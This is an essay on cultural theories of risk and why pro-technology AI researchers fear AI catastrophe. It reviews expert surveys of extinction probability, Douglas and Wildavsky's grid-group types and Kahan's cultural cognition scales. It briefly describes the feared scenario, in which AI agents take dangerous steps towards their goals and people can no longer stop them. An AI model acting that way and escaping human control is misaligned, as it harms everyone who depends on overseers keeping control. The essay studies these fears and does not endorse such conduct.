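# Cultural theories of risk and fear of AI catastrophe among pro-technology researchers

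## Why fear of AI catastrophe among technology enthusiasts looks odd

Cultural theories of risk, which come mostly from anthropology, political science and psychology, try to explain why people in the same society fear different things. They all claim that people attend most to the dangers that fit their values and their way of living with others. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the best-known version, cultural theory, in *Risk and Culture* (1982). It sorts people into four types, including individualists, who prefer a society of free competition and bargaining with few fixed ranks. According to the theory, individualists are relaxed about new technology, partly because alarm about it often leads to limits on what people may make and sell.

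Advanced artificial intelligence is a hard case for that expectation. Some of the people who fear it most build it for a living. Many of them like nearly all other technology, and commentators often describe them as libertarians, people who want government to do little beyond protecting persons and property. If that description is right, they fear AI even though the theory predicts they would not.

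The AI catastrophe they fear is human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or comparable global harm caused by advanced AI. Lost jobs, deepfakes and biased software do not count, however serious. In the scenario that worries many safety researchers, nobody intends the harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes people handing more and more work to AI agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal and may take dangerous steps to reach it. The fear is that people will at some point be unable to stop them. Those who give AI catastrophe a substantial probability are "concerned" and those who give it a negligible one are "sceptical", though a sceptic in this sense may worry a great deal about AI's other harms.

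### How likely AI researchers think it is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The most quoted is the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace and colleagues asked some of its 2,778 respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

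AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later wave of answers, collected in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. On the same general question, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubled median probably overstates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and a modest shift of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points.

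Individual researchers' estimates vary widely around both averages. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 2023 answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That overstates the disagreement a little, but any account of why some researchers are concerned must also allow for colleagues with much the same training who are not.

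All such figures vary with the wording of the question and with who answers it. In the 2023 wave, one group of respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another group, asked about AI advances causing the same outcome in any way, gave a median of 5%, although this question includes the first. No individual was inconsistent, but the gap suggests that people hold these numbers loosely. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

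Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on how a survey defines catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts from May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so a loss of control that killed no one would not count. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. That study used a much lower threshold of about a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded the dollar figure, so the result is not a forecast of anything like extinction.

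*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a close variant of the AI Impacts question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer before anyone had spoken was between 40% and 60%, but people who attend such an event are not a representative sample. The AI Impacts sample has a milder version of the same problem. In the latest wave, about 10% of the researchers who received an invitation replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 wave because he thought many of the questions took the doomers' perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the figures are too high. But staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because they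 publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, and some of the loudest warnings come from them.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there (the effort to make AI systems act on human values), publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher figures from other insiders. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These few statements cannot establish how common such views are inside the companies, but they show that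 some insiders hold them.

### Specialists usually worry less than the public

Research on older technologies would lead one to expect the opposite. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported how several groups of Americans ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first. Professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth, below swimming. The assessors' rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths fairly closely, while lay people gave weight to other things, such as whether a hazard could kill many people at once and whether they had a choice about facing it.

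Slovic's experts specialised in risk, not reactors, so the comparison does not quite show that working closely with a technology makes people less afraid of it. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith came closer to showing this in *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), which found that physicists, chemists and engineers saw less risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than life scientists did. This may be because people who dread a technology seldom train to work in it, while those who do train learn how its safeguards work and later depend on it for their income. All three reasons ought to apply to people who build AI.

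AI experts still follow the old pattern of being more optimistic than the public about the technology's general promise. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that 33% of AI practitioners viewed AI's long-term impact favourably, compared with 10% of the public. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 American survey, the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public.

The pattern is much less clear for views of danger. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, the median expert said 62% and the median member of the public 35%. This is the reverse of the nuclear case, though the harm in question falls far short of AI catastrophe. Many members of the public also worry about catastrophe itself. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* summarises a September 2026 poll across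 six Western countries, in which between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Because "moderate" does not translate into a percentage, these data cannot show whether experts or the public fear extinction more. Still, AI specialists are not clearly calmer than the public, whereas nuclear specialists were.

Some people are both hopeful and fearful about AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts wave, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from machines able to outperform humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, so about a third of all respondents were optimists who took disaster seriously. This combination is unusual. In a 1994 study of how people judge a range of technologies and activities, Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that those who saw more benefit in something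 tended to see less risk in it.

### Three premises in conflict

The puzzle comes from three claims, each plausible when taken alone:

1. Pro-technology individualists worry little about technological danger.
2. The researchers most worried about AI are pro-technology individualists.
3. Those researchers are very worried.

If the opening claim holds without exception, the other two contradict it. But few defenders of cultural theory would put it so strongly. They describe tendencies, which allow for many exceptions. Individualists can tend to be less concerned even if most of the concerned researchers are individualists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 AI researchers are individualists, and that 20% of the individualists are concerned, compared with 40% of the rest. Individualists are then half as likely to be concerned, as the theory predicts, yet they make up 180 of the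 220 concerned researchers because most researchers in the field are individualists. A fair test has to compare concerned researchers with sceptical ones, because the worldview of the concerned alone proves nothing.

The puzzle remains because the arithmetic does not explain the level of worry. If the field has many people whom the theory expects to worry little about technological danger, it is odd that half of the researchers in the latest survey gave extinction or something similar at least a one in ten chance.

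One response is to deny a premise. The worried researchers may not be individualists, which surveys of their politics could test. Their worry may also be shallower than the percentages suggest. Portfolio's report mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. That result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still have more pressing concerns, but it is evidence against the view that the whole field is frightened. Finally, the link between individualism and calm may be weaker than its proponents thought, or it may hold only for hazards such as pollution and nuclear waste, where the obvious remedy is to restrain business.

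Another response is to keep all three claims as rough truths and add an exception for AI. An individualist might reason that a reactor or a pesticide leaves people free to run their own lives, whereas a machine that outthinks everyone may not. But unless the theory gives some reason to expect this exception, and to expect it of these people, a defender could add another after every failed prediction, and the theory would then predict nothing.

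Worldviews may also explain little of the disagreement. Researchers may differ because they have read different things or seen different systems up close. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. If exposure to the arguments separates the concerned from the sceptical, a researcher's pro-market views may have little bearing on whether they fear catastrophe.

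### Liking technology, wanting little government, valuing competition

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the phrase "pro-technology individualist", which combines traits that don't always occur together. A technophile expects most new technology to do more good than harm. This attitude doesn't imply any particular politics. The French engineers who built a national fleet of reactors under a state-owned utility were technophiles, but they did not favor small government. A libertarian wants the state to do little, but may still dislike modern technology, as do some people who move to remote land to get away from both. An individualist in the sense of cultural theory wants a society where people compete and bargain freely and are not tightly bound by rank or group. Many entrepreneurs fit that description and still willingly accept public subsidies.

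Cultural theory makes its prediction about individualists. A career in AI is, at best, evidence that someone is a technophile, and the press mostly uses the term "libertarian". Treating these labels as interchangeable can make the fear look odd without any evidence that the concerned researchers are individualists.

The enthusiasm for technology among people who fear AI catastrophe is easy to document. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He has also put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes that figure alongside a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, that machines of superhuman intelligence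 are "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman credited technology with carrying people from the Stone Age to the industrial era and looked forward to further progress. The plainest case is Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who is a technologist but not an AI researcher. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) is a long defence of technology in general, but one section argues that AI is "fundamentally different from other tech" and calls for unusual care.

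None of this makes concerned technologists libertarians, and some of what they ask for fits poorly with that label. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to build the means to slow AI development. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, stresses that the signatories wanted governments to have the tools ready in case AI begins to improve itself faster than anyone can control, and were not asking for a pause. They wanted governments involved because no company racing its rivals can slow down alone without falling behind. A libertarian could sign such a statement on the ground that protecting people from being killed is among the few proper tasks of a state, but someone with no objection to regulation could sign it too, so signing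 it does not show that a person is a libertarian.

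## Cultural theory: how forms of social life select dangers

The prediction that individualists are relaxed about new technology grew out of research on taboo. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), Mary Douglas argued that rules about pollution and defilement, which Europeans had treated as a mark of primitive thinking, also exist in modern societies and help hold a social order together. The sociologist Basil Bernstein objected that people differ greatly in how much disorder bothers them. A painter, for example, may insist on a clean palette but live happily in filth. Douglas agreed, and in *Natural Symbols* (1970) she proposed a way of comparing societies that allowed for such differences.

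Douglas had developed it from studies of witchcraft and ancestor cults in Africa. In *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*, she recalls how it was later applied to modern technology. Anger at nuclear power in the United States baffled Aaron Wildavsky, since the public had trusted it only two decades before. After he became president of the Russell Sage Foundation in New York in 1976, he invited her to work on the problem with him, and together they wrote *Risk and Culture*.

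### Two dimensions and four types

The scheme has two dimensions, group and grid. Group is how far a person's life is bound up with a closed set of other people. It is low for someone who attends church once a year and very high for a nun. Grid is how far rules and ranks prescribe a person's role. Bernstein's research on English families provides an example. In high-grid families, the youngest child went to bed first and the eldest last, everyone had a fixed seat at the table, and nobody argued about it. In low-grid families, children could challenge any rule and bargain over bedtime. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) takes up a shorter version, in which group limits whom people deal with and grid limits how they deal with them.

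Crossing low and high grid with low and high group gives four types.

| Type | Grid | Group | Preferred order | Typical fears | Usual culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Low | Low | Free competition and bargaining | Economic disruption, limits on enterprise | Governments that meddle with markets |
| Egalitarian | Low | High | A voluntary community of equals | Pollution, irreversible damage from industry | Big companies and the officials who side with them |
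| Hierarchist | High | High | Ranks and offices, each with its duties | Disorder, crime, foreign threats | People who break the rules or leave their place |
| Fatalist | High | Low | None they expect to get | Whatever happens next | Bad luck, or an anonymous "they" |

The preferences and fears are supposed to follow from the problems that people in each position face. Individualists have no group or system of ranks to settle matters for them, so they negotiate everything, and competition is the main check on what anyone does. They value opportunity and resent whatever limits it. A hierarchy can coordinate large numbers of people, but only while they keep to their roles, so hierarchists fear disorder.

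Egalitarians are closely tied to one another and reject rank, so nobody has secure authority and disputes are hard to end. In Douglas's early account, such a group's only real punishment is expulsion, which it is reluctant to use. Believing that the outside world is wicked then helps keep order in the group, as rank does elsewhere. Fatalists live under rules that other people make and have no group to back them. Douglas's examples include prisoners, the very poor and the Queen of England, because protocol constrained nearly everything she did.

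The names of the types vary by author. Douglas came to prefer "positional" for the hierarchist's culture, "isolate" for the fatalist and "enclave" for the egalitarian's group. Michael Thompson (1980), in *An Outline of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, added a fifth type, the hermit, who avoids all coercive ties with other people. Most writing on risk omits hermits because they stay out of policy disputes. All the types are extremes, and real people and organisations mix them.

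### How naming a danger strengthens a way of life

People face more dangers than they can attend to. Douglas and Wildavsky asked how a society comes to guard against some and neglect others. One of their cases, which Ian Hacking retold in a review for The New York Review of Books (1982), is a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but worried especially about barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. Severity alone seems unlikely to explain that list.

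The Hima of Uganda, who herd cattle, held that anyone who had eaten vegetables must fast for twelve hours and purge before drinking milk, or the cows would suffer. Cows sometimes fall ill, so there were always misfortunes the belief could explain. The belief also implied that the neighbouring farmers, who lived on vegetables, could not safely keep cattle. The Hima saw the rule as protecting their herds, but it also protected them from competition and from merging with the farmers.

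Douglas and Wildavsky thought that modern societies select dangers in much the same way. A way of life lasts only while enough people support it, and it competes with other ways of life for those people. When something goes wrong, or looks as if it might, people ask who is responsible. They more readily believe accusations that fit their idea of right conduct, so they tend to blame behaviour that would undermine their own way of life. Such accusations discourage members from that behaviour and discredit the outsiders who practise it. Both effects strengthen the way of life, and as people become more attached to it, they believe the next such accusation more easily.

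The dangers selected in this way can be real. Bad water was a constant hazard in fourteenth-century Europe, but according to Tansey and O'Riordan it became a political matter only when persecutors accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Douglas called this the forensic use of danger, because accusers use a hazard to build a case against someone.

Wildavsky said more bluntly, in Michael Phillips's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, that people "choose what to fear, to support their way of life". He compared critics of industry to a grocer who ruins a rival by spreading a rumour that the rival's sour cream causes cancer. The comparison suggests a cynical trick, but the theory does not require one. Douglas (1989), in *A Typology of Cultures*, wrote that people are neither knaves nor fools and that they act on what they believe. Egalitarians who think the earth is fragile cut their own consumption, and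 entrepreneurs who think it is robust invest in expansion.

People of different types can also agree that a hazard is real but disagree about what is to blame. Thompson's *Cultural Theory, Climate Change and Clumsiness* describes three stories about global warming from the mid-1990s debate. Egalitarians blamed the profit motive and reckless consumption in rich countries. Hierarchists blamed uncontrolled population growth in poor countries and wanted experts to manage it. Individualists blamed subsidies and trade barriers, which keep prices from reflecting the scarcity of natural resources. Fatalists had no story, because people who think nothing can be done do not join the debate. An individualist can therefore admit that a technological danger is serious, as long as the explanation does not blame free competition.

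*Risk and Culture* focused on a conflict between the "center" and the "border" of American society. The center consisted of markets and hierarchies, which held power and expected the future to resemble the past. The border consisted of protest groups, many of them enclaves, which the book argued need the fear of a distant catastrophe to keep their members. Thompson, Richard Ellis and Wildavsky generalised the conflict in *Cultural Theory* (1990), arguing that every society contains all four types and that each type defines itself by opposition to the others. Douglas concluded that new facts will not end a dispute about a major danger, because each side dismisses evidence from the other's institutions and treats compromise as betrayal. That is too strong as a general rule, since public opinion on nuclear power had changed sharply within twenty years.

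### Four views of nature

Blame depends on beliefs about how the world works. People who believe the planet can absorb any amount of smoke have no grounds to blame a factory owner for endangering it. The ecologist C. S. Holling found that people who work with forests, fisheries and grasslands hold one of a few assumptions about how nature responds to disturbance. Thompson and other cultural theorists matched those assumptions to the four types. The usual illustration is a ball on a surface whose shape determines how the ball moves when pushed.

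- For the individualist, the ball lies at the bottom of a bowl. However hard someone pushes it, it rolls back, so people can afford to experiment.
- For the egalitarian, it balances on top of an upturned bowl. The slightest push may send it off for good, so everyone must tread lightly.
- For the hierarchist, it sits in a dip between two humps. Small pushes do no harm, but a large one carries it over the edge. Experts have to find out where the edge is, and rules have to keep people away from it.
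- For the fatalist, it lies on a flat surface and may roll anywhere. Pushing it teaches nobody anything, and planning is a waste of time.

Thompson's *The Cultural Construction of Nature and the Natural Destruction of Culture* (1984) explains how each view of nature supports the social order that its holders prefer. Individualists defend large differences in wealth on the ground that one person's gain need not be another's loss. This defence works well if nature is generous and rewards skill, but it fails if the stock of resources is fixed, because whatever the winners take then leaves less for everyone else. Egalitarians need the stock to be small and fragile, because equal shares then look like the only decent arrangement and outsiders who take more become culprits. Hierarchists need nature to be generous within limits that only trained people can locate, because that is a good reason to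 give those people authority.

Douglas thought that each picture summed up a great deal of real experience with ecosystems, and that only events could prove any of them right or wrong. The views of nature should therefore matter most where evidence is thin, as it is with a technology nobody has yet used on a large scale. Thompson added that a view of nature filters out much of the bad news, but the harm from ignoring the rest can eventually grow until its holders notice, a moment he called surprise. According to Swedlow's *Cultural Surprises as Sources of Sudden, Big Policy Change*, a major complaint against cultural theories is that they cannot explain political change, and cultural theorists have since used Thompson's idea to answer it.

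### What each type should say about a new technology

Suppose a powerful technology arrives and nobody yet knows what it will do. In the picture, the technology is the push, and the surface is whatever the technology might upset, such as an ecosystem or an economy.

Individualists should want people to be free to build and sell the technology and to correct mistakes as they appear, a policy of trial and error that Wildavsky later defended. Thompson's 1980 paper describes the entrepreneur as someone who sees risk as opportunity and assumes that the long term will be much like the short term. Such a person should be unmoved by a warning of disaster in thirty years but immediately alarmed by a proposal to require a licence for experiments. If the technology disappoints, individualists will suspect that officials obstructed it.

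Hierarchists will probably accept a technology if a competent authority is in charge of it. They will ask which experts have certified it and who may operate it, and they will worry most about unauthorized use. The French engineers who built reactors for a state-owned utility would fit this description.

Cultural theory predicts that egalitarians will oppose a new technology until its makers prove that it is harmless. They should be most suspicious when a large company or a government department will control it and when the people who bear the risk are not the people who profit. They need not dislike machines in general, and a device that neighbours can own and repair together may appeal to them strongly. Fatalists should pay little attention, because they expect others to decide the matter and expect to live with the result.

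Douglas said that the theory is not determinist, and personal temperament or a job in the industry may easily outweigh its predictions. The predictions also concern which dangers people pick out, so an individualist may still worry a great deal about inflation or a new regulator.

### Nuclear power as an example

In the 1984 paper, Thompson applied the types to the American energy debate, which the political scientist David Orr had divided into three positions. People who held the first, which Thompson treated as individualist, thought the problem was a shortage of energy. They trusted energy companies to supply more, wanted as little government as possible and feared economic disruption. In the long run they looked to fusion and to breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they consume.

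Hierarchists thought the country wasted energy, and they gave the main role to government agencies. They stressed risks that concern a state, such as dependence on foreign suppliers and wars over energy. They wanted conservation first, then the same reactors.

Egalitarians saw society itself as the problem. They wanted active citizens to keep watch on the government, and they were the ones who stressed technological accidents, climate change and the exhaustion of resources. Their solution was decentralised power from the sun, wind and plants. Orr's scheme leaves out fatalists, who by definition take no part in such debates. A fatalist who lived beside a reactor would presumably say that nobody had asked them and that they could not change when they would die.

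Individualists and hierarchists both supported nuclear reactors, though they disagreed about how much the state should be involved. This is roughly what the theory predicts. A reactor is large, only specialists can run it, and it serves an economy that egalitarians already think unjust, so it gives them a very good example to use against big industry.

Thompson had offered a further explanation in 1980 that depends less on symbols. Entrepreneurs had long passed many of their risks on to people with little power to object. Coal mining killed miners, but an accident at a nuclear plant could kill anyone, including people well able to organise a protest. One could reach the same conclusion without cultural theory by comparing who bore the risks of the two industries.

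Wildavsky told Phillips that about 95% of nuclear engineers and physicists thought nuclear power was a good deal, that perhaps 60% of the public were wary of it, and that 99% of people in public-interest lobbies opposed it. He concluded that knowledge has no relationship to which risks people accept. His figures, which he seems to have meant as illustrations, do not support a claim that broad. If the lobbyists were well informed, their opposition suggests that people can understand a technology and still reject it. But the gap between the engineers and the public could still reflect training or choice of career.

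### Objections and replies

Critics have complained that the theory explains beliefs by their benefits. A belief that holds a group together may have arisen for some other reason. Functional explanations, which account for a thing by what it does for a larger whole, have long faced this objection. Spickard's entry on Douglas in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* describes her book *How Institutions Think* (1986) as a "neofunctionalist" account of where ideas come from.

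A defender of the theory has to show how a belief's benefit to the group helps sustain the belief. In Thompson's account, people who share a social position reward some actions and punish others, so they punish a member who plays down the accepted danger. Groups without a shared enemy may also break up sooner, in which case most surviving groups will have one. Both processes are plausible, but researchers have to observe them in each case rather than infer them from the diagram. Douglas learned this from studies of small fundamentalist communities in Israel. The scheme implied that their leaders should fear defection and condemn everyone outside. But the state subsidised the communities, they were on good terms with mainstream society, and their leaders had no such fear. She concluded that enclaves needed a fresh study.

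A related worry is that the theory can become circular. If the only evidence that a group is an enclave is that it fears catastrophe, then calling it an enclave does not explain the fear. This mistake is easy to make because the theory treats values and social relations as two aspects of the same thing. Per Selle (1991) notes in *Culture and the Study of Politics*, a mostly sympathetic critique, that it therefore makes no sense within the theory to ask which comes first, and that the theory does not explain how people come to choose one culture over another.

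The remedy is to measure social relations separately from beliefs. Thompson insisted in 1980 that his hypothesis would fail if people's social positions, strategies and beliefs did not line up as he had specified. In 1985 Jonathan Gross and Steve Rayner devised a way to score group, using measures such as how often members meet and the share of time they spend together. They illustrated the method with an invented dispute over a nuclear plant and acknowledged that applying it to a real dispute would be extremely difficult.

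Without such measurements, a theorist can classify almost anyone after the fact. Selle found an example in *Risk and Culture*, which compares two groups that opposed nuclear power. The Clamshell Alliance had strict rules for making decisions, while the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power was informal. If grid measures how bound by rules a group is, the Alliance should score higher. Douglas and Wildavsky scored it lower because its rules existed to stop leaders from emerging. Their judgement makes sense if grid means rank, but then the meaning of grid has changed. The 1990 book partly fixes this by defining grid by prescriptions that come from outside, since rules that members adopt to keep one another equal arguably do not count.

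Thompson's main example has a similar weakness. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a huge oil storage structure, in the Atlantic, and the British government approved. Greenpeace activists landed on it by helicopter, German motorists stopped buying Shell petrol, and the company gave up the plan. Thompson argues that anyone who thinks only in terms of markets and hierarchies will keep being surprised by such defeats, whereas cultural theory makes "predictive sense" of them. But he assigned the parties to their types when he already knew the outcome. The case of nuclear power leaves the same room for hindsight. If individualists had turned against reactors, a theorist could have called their hostility typical of individualists, because reactors depend on public money and close regulation. A prediction about any technology is a much better test of the theory if the researcher has written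 down in advance who belongs to which type and what each type should think.

To do that, the researcher must also know what the types classify. Selle observed that they seem to apply sometimes to whole societies, sometimes to organisations and sometimes to individuals. Cultural theorists disagree about individuals, and Tansey and O'Riordan describe two hypotheses. Douglas favoured the stability hypothesis, that people look for similar surroundings in every part of their lives, so a child of a hierarchical family will tend to choose a hierarchical employer. Rayner favoured the mobility hypothesis, that people may change their arguments as they move from one setting to another. In a hospital he studied, the surgeons worked in a competitive, individualist culture and the radiation protection officer in one with many rules. On Rayner's view, one of those surgeons might argue differently at a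 parish meeting.

Whether types belong to persons or to situations affects any test of the theory on scientists or engineers. A questionnaire about values can identify types that belong to persons, but if types belong to situations, the researcher has to examine how people work together, and their opinions about markets may reveal little. Most survey research assumes that values are fairly stable. Dan Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* presents the best-known version of that research and describes it as only one of several competing ways to interpret and test Douglas and Wildavsky's claims.

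The most heated objection was that *Risk and Culture* belittled environmental fears. Hacking admired the book's ideas but called its theoretical map "scanty and ill-tested", and he protested that some pollution is real. He pointed out that cows do not generally get sick because a Hima person has eaten vegetables, whereas most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. Douglas had taught for years in London, not far from a liquefied natural gas plant. In 1978, the British government estimated that each year there was a one in a thousand chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people. Hacking asked whether anyone needed sociology to explain why people were scared.

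Douglas later conceded part of this. In *Natural Symbols (1973)* (2007), an essay for The American Interest, she wrote that she and Wildavsky had both started with a negative view of enclaves and that it showed in the book. She added that this was awkward because they were promoting the theory as a way to correct for that kind of bias. She never denied that the dangers might be real. In 1988 she told a congress of sociologists in Zürich that the evidence of damage to the biosphere had convinced her and that she was afraid of global warming. She also admitted that she preferred an idealised hierarchy, and that her view of nature, as robust only within limits, happened to suit it.

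The theory can explain why a group went looking for a danger, but it can't establish whether the danger exists. Writing in 1980, Thompson doubted much of what enclaves say about threats to the human race, and suspected that these were often threats to the group's own cohesion. Yet he thought that people who search so hard for hidden dangers would sometimes find a real one that everyone else had missed.

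## Cultural cognition: measuring worldviews and their effects

Researchers can use surveys to measure ways of life indirectly, by asking people what sort of society they want. Karl Dake, whose doctoral work Wildavsky supervised at Berkeley, tried this around 1990 with two surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents. The surveys had another purpose, so Dake picked out the political statements that seemed to fit each way of life. He counted people as individualists if they agreed with items such as "In this country, the most able rise to the top" and "I support less government regulation of business". One egalitarian item was a call for a "fairness revolution" in the distribution of goods, and one hierarchist item was a complaint that young people lacked discipline. Dake later added fatalist items, such as "Cooperating with others rarely works".

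*Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes two faults in these scales. Researchers who reused them often found that people's answers to items on the same scale were inconsistent. And because each type had its own scale, one person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, in which case the theory makes no clear prediction about what that person will fear. The wording of the egalitarian scale also builds in some correlation with fear of technology. One item blames "technological growth" for hindering brotherhood, another calls the misuse of scientific knowledge a very serious problem, and anyone who is afraid of technology will tend to agree with both.

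It is also unclear how much Dake's individualists cared about freedom in general. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, gave the original scales to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. High scorers on individualism worried more about federal over-regulation (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) but less about restrictions on civil liberties (−0.33). The scale seems to have measured confidence in business more than a dislike of being controlled.

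### Kahan's two scales

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators replaced the separate scales with two continuous ones. The first, which represents grid, runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. The second, which represents group, runs from individualism to communitarianism, the view that society should look after its members and may limit their choices to do so. Each person gets one score on each scale, so nobody can score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

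The short version has six items per scale. Agreeing that "The government should stop telling people how to live their lives" counts towards individualism, while agreeing that the state should pursue shared goals more actively, even if that limits personal freedom, counts against it. On the other scale, agreeing that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" counts towards hierarchy, and agreeing that discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem counts towards egalitarianism. In American samples, people answer the items within each scale consistently.

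All six of the short individualism items are about government. A libertarian therefore scores as an individualist almost by definition, while an entrepreneur who loves competition but welcomes an active state may not. Most items on the hierarchy scale concern race, sex and equal rights, but two concern economic inequality, including "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal". Someone who strongly opposes both discrimination and redistribution will score as egalitarian on some items and hierarchical on others, and may end up near the middle. Douglas told Kahan's group that the measures had an American feel, especially in their picture of hierarchy.

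### The egalitarian individualist

The original typology treats egalitarians and individualists as separate, rival types. On Kahan's scales, a person can easily be both, by disliking ranks based on sex, race or class and also disliking government interference. For an experiment on vaccines, Kahan's group invented policy experts whose values people could guess from a photograph and a list of publications. The egalitarian individualist had supposedly written *A Free Market Defense of Workplace Equality* and *Stop Treating Us Like Infants*.

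*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) lists the risk beliefs that go with each combination of scores. The table leaves out people near the middle of either scale.

| Combination | Position | Tends to see little risk in | Tends to see high risk in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | High grid, low group | Industry and technology | Restricting gun ownership |
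| Egalitarian communitarian | Low grid, high group | Restricting gun ownership | Industry and technology |
| Hierarchical communitarian | High grid, high group | Compulsory psychiatric treatment | Abortion, for the woman's health |
| Egalitarian individualist | Low grid, low group | Abortion, for the woman's health | Compulsory psychiatric treatment |

Kahan's categories do not match Douglas's neatly. Douglas put the individualist at low grid and low group, where Kahan puts the egalitarian individualist. Kahan's hierarchical individualist, who is relaxed about technology, takes the fatalist's place at high grid and low group. Kahan defends the change with the example of a cowboy who resents outside interference with his ranch but runs it by strict rank, with his wife, children and ranch hands all in their places. Such a man is not a fatalist, because he has plenty of control over his life.

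The 2012 paper reports a survey of 1,540 American adults that gives a rough idea of where egalitarian individualists stand on technology. Concern about climate change and nuclear power fell with individualism and rose with egalitarianism, which had the larger effect. If the two effects simply add up, a person one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) more individualist and one more egalitarian than average is about 0.16 standard deviations more worried than average about climate change and 0.12 more worried about nuclear power. A person who is equally individualist but one standard deviation more hierarchical than average is 0.76 less worried about climate change and 0.36 less worried about nuclear power.

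An individualist with an average score on hierarchy was therefore less worried than most people, but a strongly egalitarian individualist was not. If the technologists who fear AI dislike inherited rank as much as regulation, their fear is less surprising than calling them "individualists" makes it seem.

### Why values might shape beliefs about risk

Douglas and Wildavsky explained beliefs about danger by how they support a way of life, while Kahan starts with what a belief does for the person who holds it. People get friendship, standing and self-respect from groups whose members share their values, and may lose them by voicing the wrong opinion. Kahan and colleagues imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change and an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Both would suffer for it at work. Neither can affect the climate by being right, so each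 is personally better off believing what their colleagues believe. Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to accept or reject factual claims for such reasons, usually without noticing.

The argument holds only if the believer has little influence over the danger. Nearly everyone has little influence over the climate, but a senior researcher at a leading AI company has more influence over the danger from AI.

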